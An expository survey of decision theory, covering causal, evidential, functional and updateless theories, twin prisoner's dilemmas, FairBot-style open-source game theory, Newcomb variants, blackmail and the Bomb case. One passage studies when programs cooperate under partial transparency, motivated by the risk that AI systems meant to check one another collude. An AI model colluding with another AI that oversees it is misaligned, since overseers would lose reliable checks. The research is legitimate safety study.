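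Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce also defend defection against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT's calculation relies on impossible outcomes in which one program cooperates and the other defects. A causal theorist can accept that these outcomes are impossible and still deny that an agent's choice controls its copy. This is the same disagreement as the one over the opaque box.

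As in Newcomb's problem, what CDT recommends depends on when the choice is made. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that a programmer who could rewrite only one of the programs after the copying should make it defect. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and mutual cooperation yields 2 rather than the 1 from mutual defection. If both programs can rewrite themselves after the copying, a CDT agent won't rewrite itself to cooperate, because it treats the copy's choice as fixed.

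### Opponents that only resemble the agent

Few opponents are exact copies. Suppose the other player matches the agent's action with probability q, whichever action the agent takes:

- Cooperating: 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q
- Defecting: 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when 4q > 3, or q > 0.75. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At q = 0.7, the values are 1.4 and 1.6, so the agent should defect.

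This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because of the payoffs. The agent's choice shifts the probability that the other player cooperates by 2q − 1, the same size of shift as in Newcomb's problem. But defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff and the other player's cooperation adds only 2, so cooperating is better only if 2q − 1 exceeds one half, rather than 0.001. The threshold for q would change with different payoffs, for example to two-thirds if mutual defection yielded 0 and a lone cooperator lost 1.

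An EDT agent can decide using only q, but an FDT agent must also know why the actions match. If two players match only because people from the same town share habits, an FDT agent defects, just as it takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's education.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the link is logical but imperfect. 80% of the time, the opponent makes the same choice as the agent, and otherwise it makes the opposite choice. In the graph, arrows run to the opponent's action from both the agent's function and a random event. The opponent cooperates with probability 0.8 if the function's output is set to "cooperate" and 0.2 if it is set to "defect", so the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

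Here the description of the problem supplies the graph, but nobody has a general method for drawing one. Such a method might have to start from a molecular description of the world and find the algorithms in it. It would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Even a complete list of exact copies would leave out the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, programs that contain a rough model of the agent, and programs that never refer to the agent but still tend to agree with it.

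Suppose one program examines a million lines of play before choosing and another examines 900,000, and they nearly always reach the same answer. They compute different functions, so they do not share a node. FDT takes as an input whether the second program would have returned a different answer if the first had. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves FDT aside partly because it is hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions.

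### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory gives each program its opponent's source code, so the programs can check for the link themselves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the field with CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code matches its own character for character. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. But CliqueBot defects even against a program that differs from it by a single space.

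FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues published the main result about FairBot in 2014, which is that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This seems circular, since each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, but it follows from Löb's theorem.

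1. Inside PA, suppose that P is provable.
2. Then it is also provable that each FairBot's opponent cooperates, so both searches succeed.
3. A FairBot whose search succeeds cooperates, so P is true. PA has therefore proved "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Both searches find the proofs they need, and both programs cooperate.

If PA proves only true statements about what the programs do, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a PA proof that its opponent cooperates.

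The same argument does not show that two FairBots defect, because a FairBot defects only if its search fails, and a proof that both defect would not make either search fail. The result therefore depends on which action needs a proof. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. A proof that two CupodBots both defect would lead both to defect, so by the same theorem they do.

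FairBot's search may never end if there is no proof to find. Andrew Critch gave a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and used a bounded form of Löb's theorem to show that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. How large k must be is an open problem, according to Levine. Other researchers replace the proof search with simulation. Their programs run the opponent's code and respond to the result. With a small probability, they act without simulating, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. If that probability is 0.01, the chain of simulations is about 100 levels deep on average.

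A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. A CDT programmer who expects to meet FairBot can submit FairBot herself, because the opponent will read her program and respond to it. Cooperation between FairBots shows how one program can establish a link to another that is written differently, without anyone drawing a graph in advance, but it does not show that she should accept an acausal theory.

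FairBot also does not compare payoffs, so it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 work, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cannot prove this about an unconditional cooperator, so it defects and earns 3.

### What the formal proofs settled

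Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about such programs in 2022. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered several of them in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). They fixed a concrete proof system, an extension of PA with names for the two actions, and proved their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. They also strengthened Critch's bounded argument, which had assumed that the proof system could verify its own proofs with effort proportional to their length, by proving a weaker bound that is sufficient.

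One open problem was what happens when FairBot with a length limit, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot with the same limit. The solution relies on a symmetry in the proof system, which treats the names of the two actions alike. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so exchanging the actions in both programs exchanges the actions they take.

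This exchange turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other. The match is then the same with the players' places reversed, so they must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot therefore earns 3 and CupodBot 0, whatever the length limit.

The formalisation also refuted a claim by Critch and his co-authors in the 2022 paper that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Once the limit on proof length is large enough, it defects against everyone. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also provable, because its "if" part is false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem it defects. The conditional it proves is a spurious counterfactual,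 and the five-and-ten problem arises in a similar way. The result also settled another problem on the list, since it means DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect against each other.

Some matches remain undecided because proving that a search fails may take longer than the search itself. One example is a program that looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. This program always cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing. Whether such a proof exists is tied to the open question of whether the system can prove in about n symbols that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction.

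Duclaux and colleagues solved another problem on the list by constructing a version of PrudentBot with a length limit. Its match against itself depends on the same kind of question, because the two copies cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues also studied CupodBot against a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". They reduced this problem to similar questions but did not solve it.

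Researchers have also studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude. Each program receives probabilities for which program it faces, and it cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough. In experiments with eight programs, those that earned more than average became more common. When each program knew its opponent exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

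Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it learns everything. With partial information, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and received information about how opponents behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. These figures assume that the undecided proofs are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

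### Agents that predict their own actions

A search for proofs gives either a definite answer or none, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, treats resemblance between agents as a matter of probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them on what it perceives. An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the whole universe, which predict the agent's actions as well as its perceptions, and updates on both. Its action can therefore be evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. It evaluates actions by conditional probability, as EDT does.

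In the paper's main example, two such agents play the dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They are identical but do not know it. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other following a policy drawn independently from the same list as its own. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from this list would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

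s = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

The factor m appears because two independent agents must both have drawn such a policy, while for copies one draw is enough. Cooperating raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by s, so it has the higher expected payoff when 2s > 1, the same gap of one half as before. If α is 0.1 and m halves with each round, s is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so the agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate in every later round.

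But m cannot fall below the prior probability of policies that always defect against a defector, so whether the agents ever cooperate depends on the prior. If that probability is one quarter, the agents defect forever unless α exceeds 0.2.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a simplicity prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much text as describing two different ones, since it is enough to describe one and say that there are two. More generally, they prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

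This does not guarantee cooperation, because the comparison is between single universes, and there are far more universes with two different agents than with two identical ones. Always defecting is also a very simple policy, so a simplicity prior gives it considerable weight, which raises the α needed for cooperation.

The outcome such agents reach depends on what they believe about actions they do not take. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from each action, including actions that nobody takes. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an embedded equilibrium if the agents agree that their choices are independent.

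Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium when the game repeats forever and players see each other's actions. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem requires a "grain of truth": each agent must give some positive weight to the universe it is really in. This is hard to arrange because the real universe contains the agent. Adding that universe to the agent's hypotheses can change how the agent behaves, and then the added universe no longer matches the real one. The paper's solution is an imagined device that reports the combined predictions of a weighted list of programs, which can themselves consult the device. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a self-consistent device of this kind exists, but their construction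 requires all agents to use the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An older construction, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions but can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt.

EDT's difficulty with actions of probability zero also arises here. While the agents are learning, the framework requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random meets this requirement. But an agent that settles on cooperating eventually becomes certain that it will cooperate, and the probability that the other agent defects, given that the first agent defects, becomes 0/0.

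The framework fills this gap by taking a limit. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. For any positive ε, the other agent is certain to defect if this one does. The framework keeps that conditional probability as ε shrinks to zero, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

Another limit gives the opposite answer. If each agent defects independently with probability ε, then when one defects, the other still cooperates with probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the value of defecting approaches 3. Both limits end in certain mutual cooperation, so nothing the agents observe can show which one is right. An embedded equilibrium has to be given the shared account of untaken actions from outside, just as FDT has to be given its graph.

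An agent can even cooperate because of a false causal belief. If it thinks that its environment copies its action, it expects its cooperation to cause the other agent's cooperation, and as long as both cooperate, it sees nothing to contradict this. When agents must also learn the payoffs, almost any behaviour can persist. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that every action it hasn't tried leads to disaster, and it can discover its mistake only by trying one.

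## Choosing after seeing: transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging and blackmail

In Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent acts before it has observed anything that depends on the prediction. In the standard versions of both, EDT, FDT and UDT recommend the same choice. Their recommendations differ when the agent first sees something that the predictor has done. An EDT or CDT agent then considers only the possibilities consistent with its observation, while an FDT or UDT agent also counts those the observation rules out, which can lead it to accept a guaranteed loss in the world it sees.

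### When the million is in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gary Drescher (2006). The participant can see into both boxes, one of which holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that both boxes were full.

Suppose she sees two full boxes. A CDT agent takes both, as in the original problem. An EDT agent now does the same, because her choice can no longer be news about a million she is looking at. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents rarely see the million. An FDT agent intervenes on what her function returns for the input "both boxes full", which is also what the predictor forecast, and leaves the $1,000. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by comparing policies:

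- Leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full, otherwise take both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Always take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent gains nothing by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her there. If survival is worth $1,000,000, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Both figures are $1,000 lower than in the transparent-box problem, so the difference between the policies is the same.

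Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a framing effect, since one story emphasizes money left behind and the other emphasizes death in the desert. They have little confidence in intuitions that shift so easily. They also mention that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved the agent's life. This difference could make the two answers consistent, because a person who cares about keeping her word has a reason to pay the driver but no such reason to leave money in a box.

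They also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an action, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had. Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to leaving the $1,000. A further argument is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold here to avoid seeing whether the million is there, although economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off.

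In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Anyone already looking at two full boxes leaves with $1,000 more by following CDT. FDT agents end up richer because they face full boxes more often. Schwarz would rather compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is the right one.

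The two tests differ over whether an agent should get credit for which situations it meets. An agent might care because, as Demski and Garrabrant describe, a predictor that reveals its forecasts can steer the agent by choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to reveal. But if the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no accurate predictor can reveal a forecast to it. An agent's pattern of responses therefore helps determine what it observes, and only a theory that ranks whole patterns takes this into account.

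### Paying for something that did not happen

The agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box at least collects a million, but in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

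Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply loses $100. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, and a UDT agent pays.

Nesov rules out several easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, it lands tails in almost all of them. The agent would receive the $10,000 only in a possibility that she knows is not real.

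One commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega had instead announced, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse to pay." Anyone who heard this would wish she were the kind of person who pays. Before the toss, she is as likely to hear this as to be asked for money, so she should want to be that kind of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter answered that the agent is no longer in that earlier position, because she knows how the coin landed. The exchange restates the disagreement without resolving it, since the wish is a reason to pay only for someone who gives weight to what she would have wanted before she knew.

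A symmetric version seems to make a stronger case for paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay either way always gain $9,900, and agents who refuse either way gain nothing. But even an EDT agent may pay if she knows that she would treat heads and tails alike, because she can then take her payment as evidence that she would have paid in the other case. If Omega asks for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, she can no longer be sure that she would treat them alike.

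A different objection introduces a second being, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying reply that someone who has met Omega has strong evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does. That is reasonable, but an updateless theory then needs to explain why the agent may update on meeting Omega and not on the coin.

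*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives part of an explanation. In its version, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails. If Omega bases the gift on what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay when it is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases the gift on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to always pay. A UDT agent therefore acts as if it had updated on a piece of evidence exactly when the predictor takes that evidence into account.

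Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent problem without Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars either way. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true probability. They play once. Bob is in another room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

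If Alice's card is low and she shows it, Bob states p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so he states p = 1 and she loses $1. With this policy, she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob states p = ½ and she loses 25 cents every time.

If Alice updates on seeing a low card, she shows it. A UDT Alice hides it, which costs her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high. Unless she is willing to take such losses, she cannot keep a secret from someone who understands her. The example requires only a capable opponent rather than Omega, which makes the case for updatelessness easier to accept.

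The game also has only two cards, and Alice knows the rules beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT as doing what the agent's earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation. A realistic agent thinks of new possibilities later. It also works out new mathematical facts, and it is a separate problem whether it should ignore those too when choosing a policy.

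### Blackmail, and predictions made from old code

In evidential blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless agent does better by refusing to pay. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and she can predict the system's behavior perfectly from its source code. If there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse, she sends it a message demanding $100 million. The message states this rule but not which condition holds.

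An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. The average losses show how expensive this is:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
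| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An agent that pays receives the message only when there is no scandal, so paying never prevents one. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a case that Eells's defence of EDT cannot handle, because the researcher's rule links refusal to scandal no matter how well the agent understands its own motives.

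CDT and FDT agents refuse, since neither treats the scandal as depending on the choice. An EDT agent that ranked policies before any message arrived would also refuse, because at that point a policy of paying is no evidence about the scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% under either policy. The error therefore comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating.

CDT also has trouble with blackmail. In what Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, the researcher has a computer virus that would cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which she would not have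 done against an agent that would refuse.

Policy selection solves this problem even with causal counterfactuals. If the researcher reads the agent's code after the agent has adopted its policy, a policy of refusing causes her not to release the virus. But in retro blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. She must predict from that code whether it will do so.

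A causal agent treats the researcher's prediction, which she made from its old code, as already fixed. If she predicted that the agent would leave itself unchanged, the virus is coming anyway, and rewriting itself to refuse would lose the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. If she predicted that it would rewrite itself, there will be no virus and rewriting gains nothing. The agent therefore leaves itself unchanged, the researcher predicts this, and the agent ends up paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the unfavourable prediction would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

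Ranking policies does not help a causal agent, because its causal graph has no arrow from its own policy to a prediction based on the old code. FDT and UDT agents suppose that their program gives the same output wherever it runs, including in the researcher's analysis. They therefore commit to refusing, and the researcher does not release the virus. Retro blackmail shows why UDT combines policy selection with a supposition about the program's output. The result also depends on an account of what follows from such a supposition, which is still missing.

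### Which agents would leave themselves unchanged

Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent able to replace its own decision theory would choose something only partly better. At time t, it prefers a successor that does well against any predictor that examines the successor after t, but that keeps reasoning causally about predictions made from code copied before t. Anyone who has the older code can still exploit the successor, and no later rewriting will remove the weakness. EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

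Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they count CDT's failure to do so against it. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this instability and maintain that it can be rational to change one's mind in this way. No proof that UDT endorses itself was published until 2025, when Demski and colleagues gave several, which they present as mathematical sketches. Their motive is AI safety, since a safe design is of little use if the system would change it. Earlier work concerned agents that had to prove things about their successors, and Löb's theorem limited what they could prove. The new proofs avoid this limit by using agents that reason with probabilities.

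The simplest result is that UDT1.1, the version that ranks whole policies, never strictly prefers to modify itself, given an assumption Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but modifies nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equivalent that produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under Policy Fairness, utility depends only on this outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good.

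The result needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. The assumption also excludes one of Schwarz's examples, in which someone sets out to harm agents because they use FDT. The result allows ties, so the agent might still modify itself if it is indifferent between doing so and staying the same.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent using UDT1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent has to think again in each situation and cannot predict everything it will do. An agent using UDT1 is closer to a realistic one because it chooses one response at a time, but its choices can fail to coordinate, as in the two numbered rooms. An agent with this problem has reason to modify itself to use UDT1.1.

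One theorem simply assumes these problems away. Their main theorem on UDT1 replaces that assumption with five others:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot trigger further modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A modification is worth as much as pretending to make it when the agent would have given the new response anyway.
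- **Faith in joint argmax.** Suppose the agent considers its best pair of responses to two observations. It expects at least as much utility from "I will choose my part of the best pair" as from the actual best pair.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose by itself is also its part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

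Under these assumptions, an agent that modifies itself can do no better than the best pair of responses. The agent expects its later self to choose its half of that pair without being modified, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. It trusts that later decision without yet knowing what it will be.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and they compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The assumptions also severely limit self-modification and require the agent to have a probability distribution that can reason about itself. Even without these weaknesses, self-endorsement would show only that the agent sees nothing wrong with its later choices when it judges them by its original beliefs, not that the theory gives good advice. Critics of updatelessness object to judging choices by those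 beliefs in the first place.

### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case meant to make the standard look absurd. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her and would have put the bomb there only if it had forecast that she would take the right-hand box. It left a note saying that it had forecast "right". It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

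CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. If her function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have forecast this and put no bomb there, saving her $100. From the earlier point of view, a policy of taking the left-hand box kills her with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking the right-hand box costs $100 for certain. She should prefer "left" unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

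MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each action will bring should take the one with the highest utility. FDT violates it here. Schwarz makes the same complaint with smaller stakes. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face blackmail again. Schwarz considers it insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, since this person is already being blackmailed.

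A commenter told Schwarz that such cases are impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and that if the blackmailer is fallible, they are rarer than the cases in which refusing helps. Schwarz replied that he had always meant a fallible predictor. He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denies that this average determines what a person facing the threat should do.

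Abram Demski defended the updateless answer in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that this account provides the probabilities for judging those agents. In the Bomb case, the stated odds are a trillion trillion to one in favour of the agent who would take the left-hand box. He compares objecting that she sometimes burns to objecting to an excellent bet because it sometimes loses.

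The comparison supports the policy but does not fully answer the objection. Unlike a gambler who has lost, the agent looking at the bomb still has a decision to make. She can pay $100 to save her life, and she needs a reason not to.

MacAskill also doubts that prior beliefs are a sensible standard. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus. By her prior beliefs, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski points out that this objection fails because a policy can depend on what she learns. Even by her prior beliefs, "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado". Policy selection differs from ordinary updating only when her response to one observation affects what happens under another, as it does with the bomb.

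Another reply is that the simulation may have seen no bomb, in which case the forecast depended on what the agent would do with an empty left-hand box. An agent who would take the empty box and now sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb never affected the forecast, so a UDT agent takes the right-hand box and lives.

If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. A purely selfish agent might reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, but that taking the left-hand box will kill her if she is real, so she would pay the $100. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". According to the reply, this is a real limitation for humans, who plausibly have such values, but less of one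 for an AI, whose designers could leave them out.

Defenders of FDT continue to respond to the bomb case. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill and Schwarz understand that FDT assumes this, but they deny that it is relevant once the agent can see the bomb.

### Acts, dispositions and commitments

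Part of the dispute may concern what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion for right action from a procedure that works well when people follow it. He proposes "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their causal consequences. On this view, it might be right to be the kind of person who pays Parfit's driver, even though the right act on arrival would be not to pay. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) maintains that decision theories concern rational choices, not desirable dispositions or the programming of AI. A commenter called this winning by definition.

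Yudkowsky and Soares think the levels should agree. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they find it strange to call another theory correct. MacAskill answers that whether her parents would be glad depends on the world she lives in and on what they know. If they knew what was in the boxes and she did not, they might hope she followed CDT.

Schwarz adds a case in which FDT agents appear to do worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends that he have children. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with existence in place of rescue. But unlike the driver, who responds to the hitchhiker's disposition, the father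 did not respond to anything about his son, so a son who followed CDT would still have been born and would have been happier.

To design successful agents, Schwarz suggests changing what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to give in to blackmail, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that almost never arise.

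Updateless theories can also be read as advice about commitment, a reading that accepts the causal theorist's use of the word "rational". The advice is that a person should resolve now always to act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. The resolution covers Parfit's driver and ordinary blackmail, and someone who keeps it will take the bomb but need not believe that her choice affects the past. Whether people can keep such a resolution when their lives are at stake is a psychological question.

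This makes the recommendations easier to accept, but the justification works only for someone who has already made the resolution. A person who first considers the problem while looking at the bomb, or after Omega's coin has landed, has no earlier commitment to keep, yet UDT tells her to act as though she had one. A commitment also cannot causally influence predictions already made from an older copy of the agent. Few humans face this problem, but a program does if someone else has its original code, and the causal argument for committing then fails in retro blackmail.

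## The five-and-ten problem

Unlike the earlier cases, the five-and-ten problem involves no predictor or copy of the agent. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows exactly how the situation works. It should take the $10. But if it also knows how it makes decisions, it can work out facts about its own choice, and those facts can distort its estimate of how much the other choice would pay.

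In the informal version in the LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10*, the agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it maximises money, so it infers that the $5 must be the larger sum and concludes that it should take the $5. Its mistake is to treat confidence in its own judgement as evidence of what an action is worth. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects that an agent can't call a choice good just because it would have been right in the circumstances where the agent imagines making it.

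Gary Drescher described the same problem in 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His agent has several numbered actions, each with a utility equal to its number. The agent has valued action 7 at 7 and now considers action 6. It reasons that if it chose action 6, which is actually worth 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, because the agent maximises utility and could have had 7.

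Drescher concluded that an agent must ignore some of what it knows when it considers a hypothetical action. If it ignores the value of action 6, it infers that the value is at least 7. If it instead ignores the fact that it maximises utility, it correctly infers a value of 6. He thought that decision theories differ in which facts they ignore.

Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that surgery on a graph ignores the right inferences. Once the agent cuts the arrows leading into its decision, it can suppose that it chooses action 6 without inferring anything about why it would do so. This answers Drescher's example, but only for an agent that already has the graph, not for one that has only source code and a proof system.

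### An agent that already knows its choice

Probabilities conditional on an action that an agent is certain not to take are undefined (0/0). An agent certain of taking the $5 therefore cannot discover that the $10 is better. An agent certain of taking the $10 likewise cannot evaluate the $5, but this does no harm because the $10 is the better choice.

This certainty is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic agent's action follows logically from its source code and its input, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows both must know its action before comparing the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with limited reasoning ability may also work out what they are going to do.

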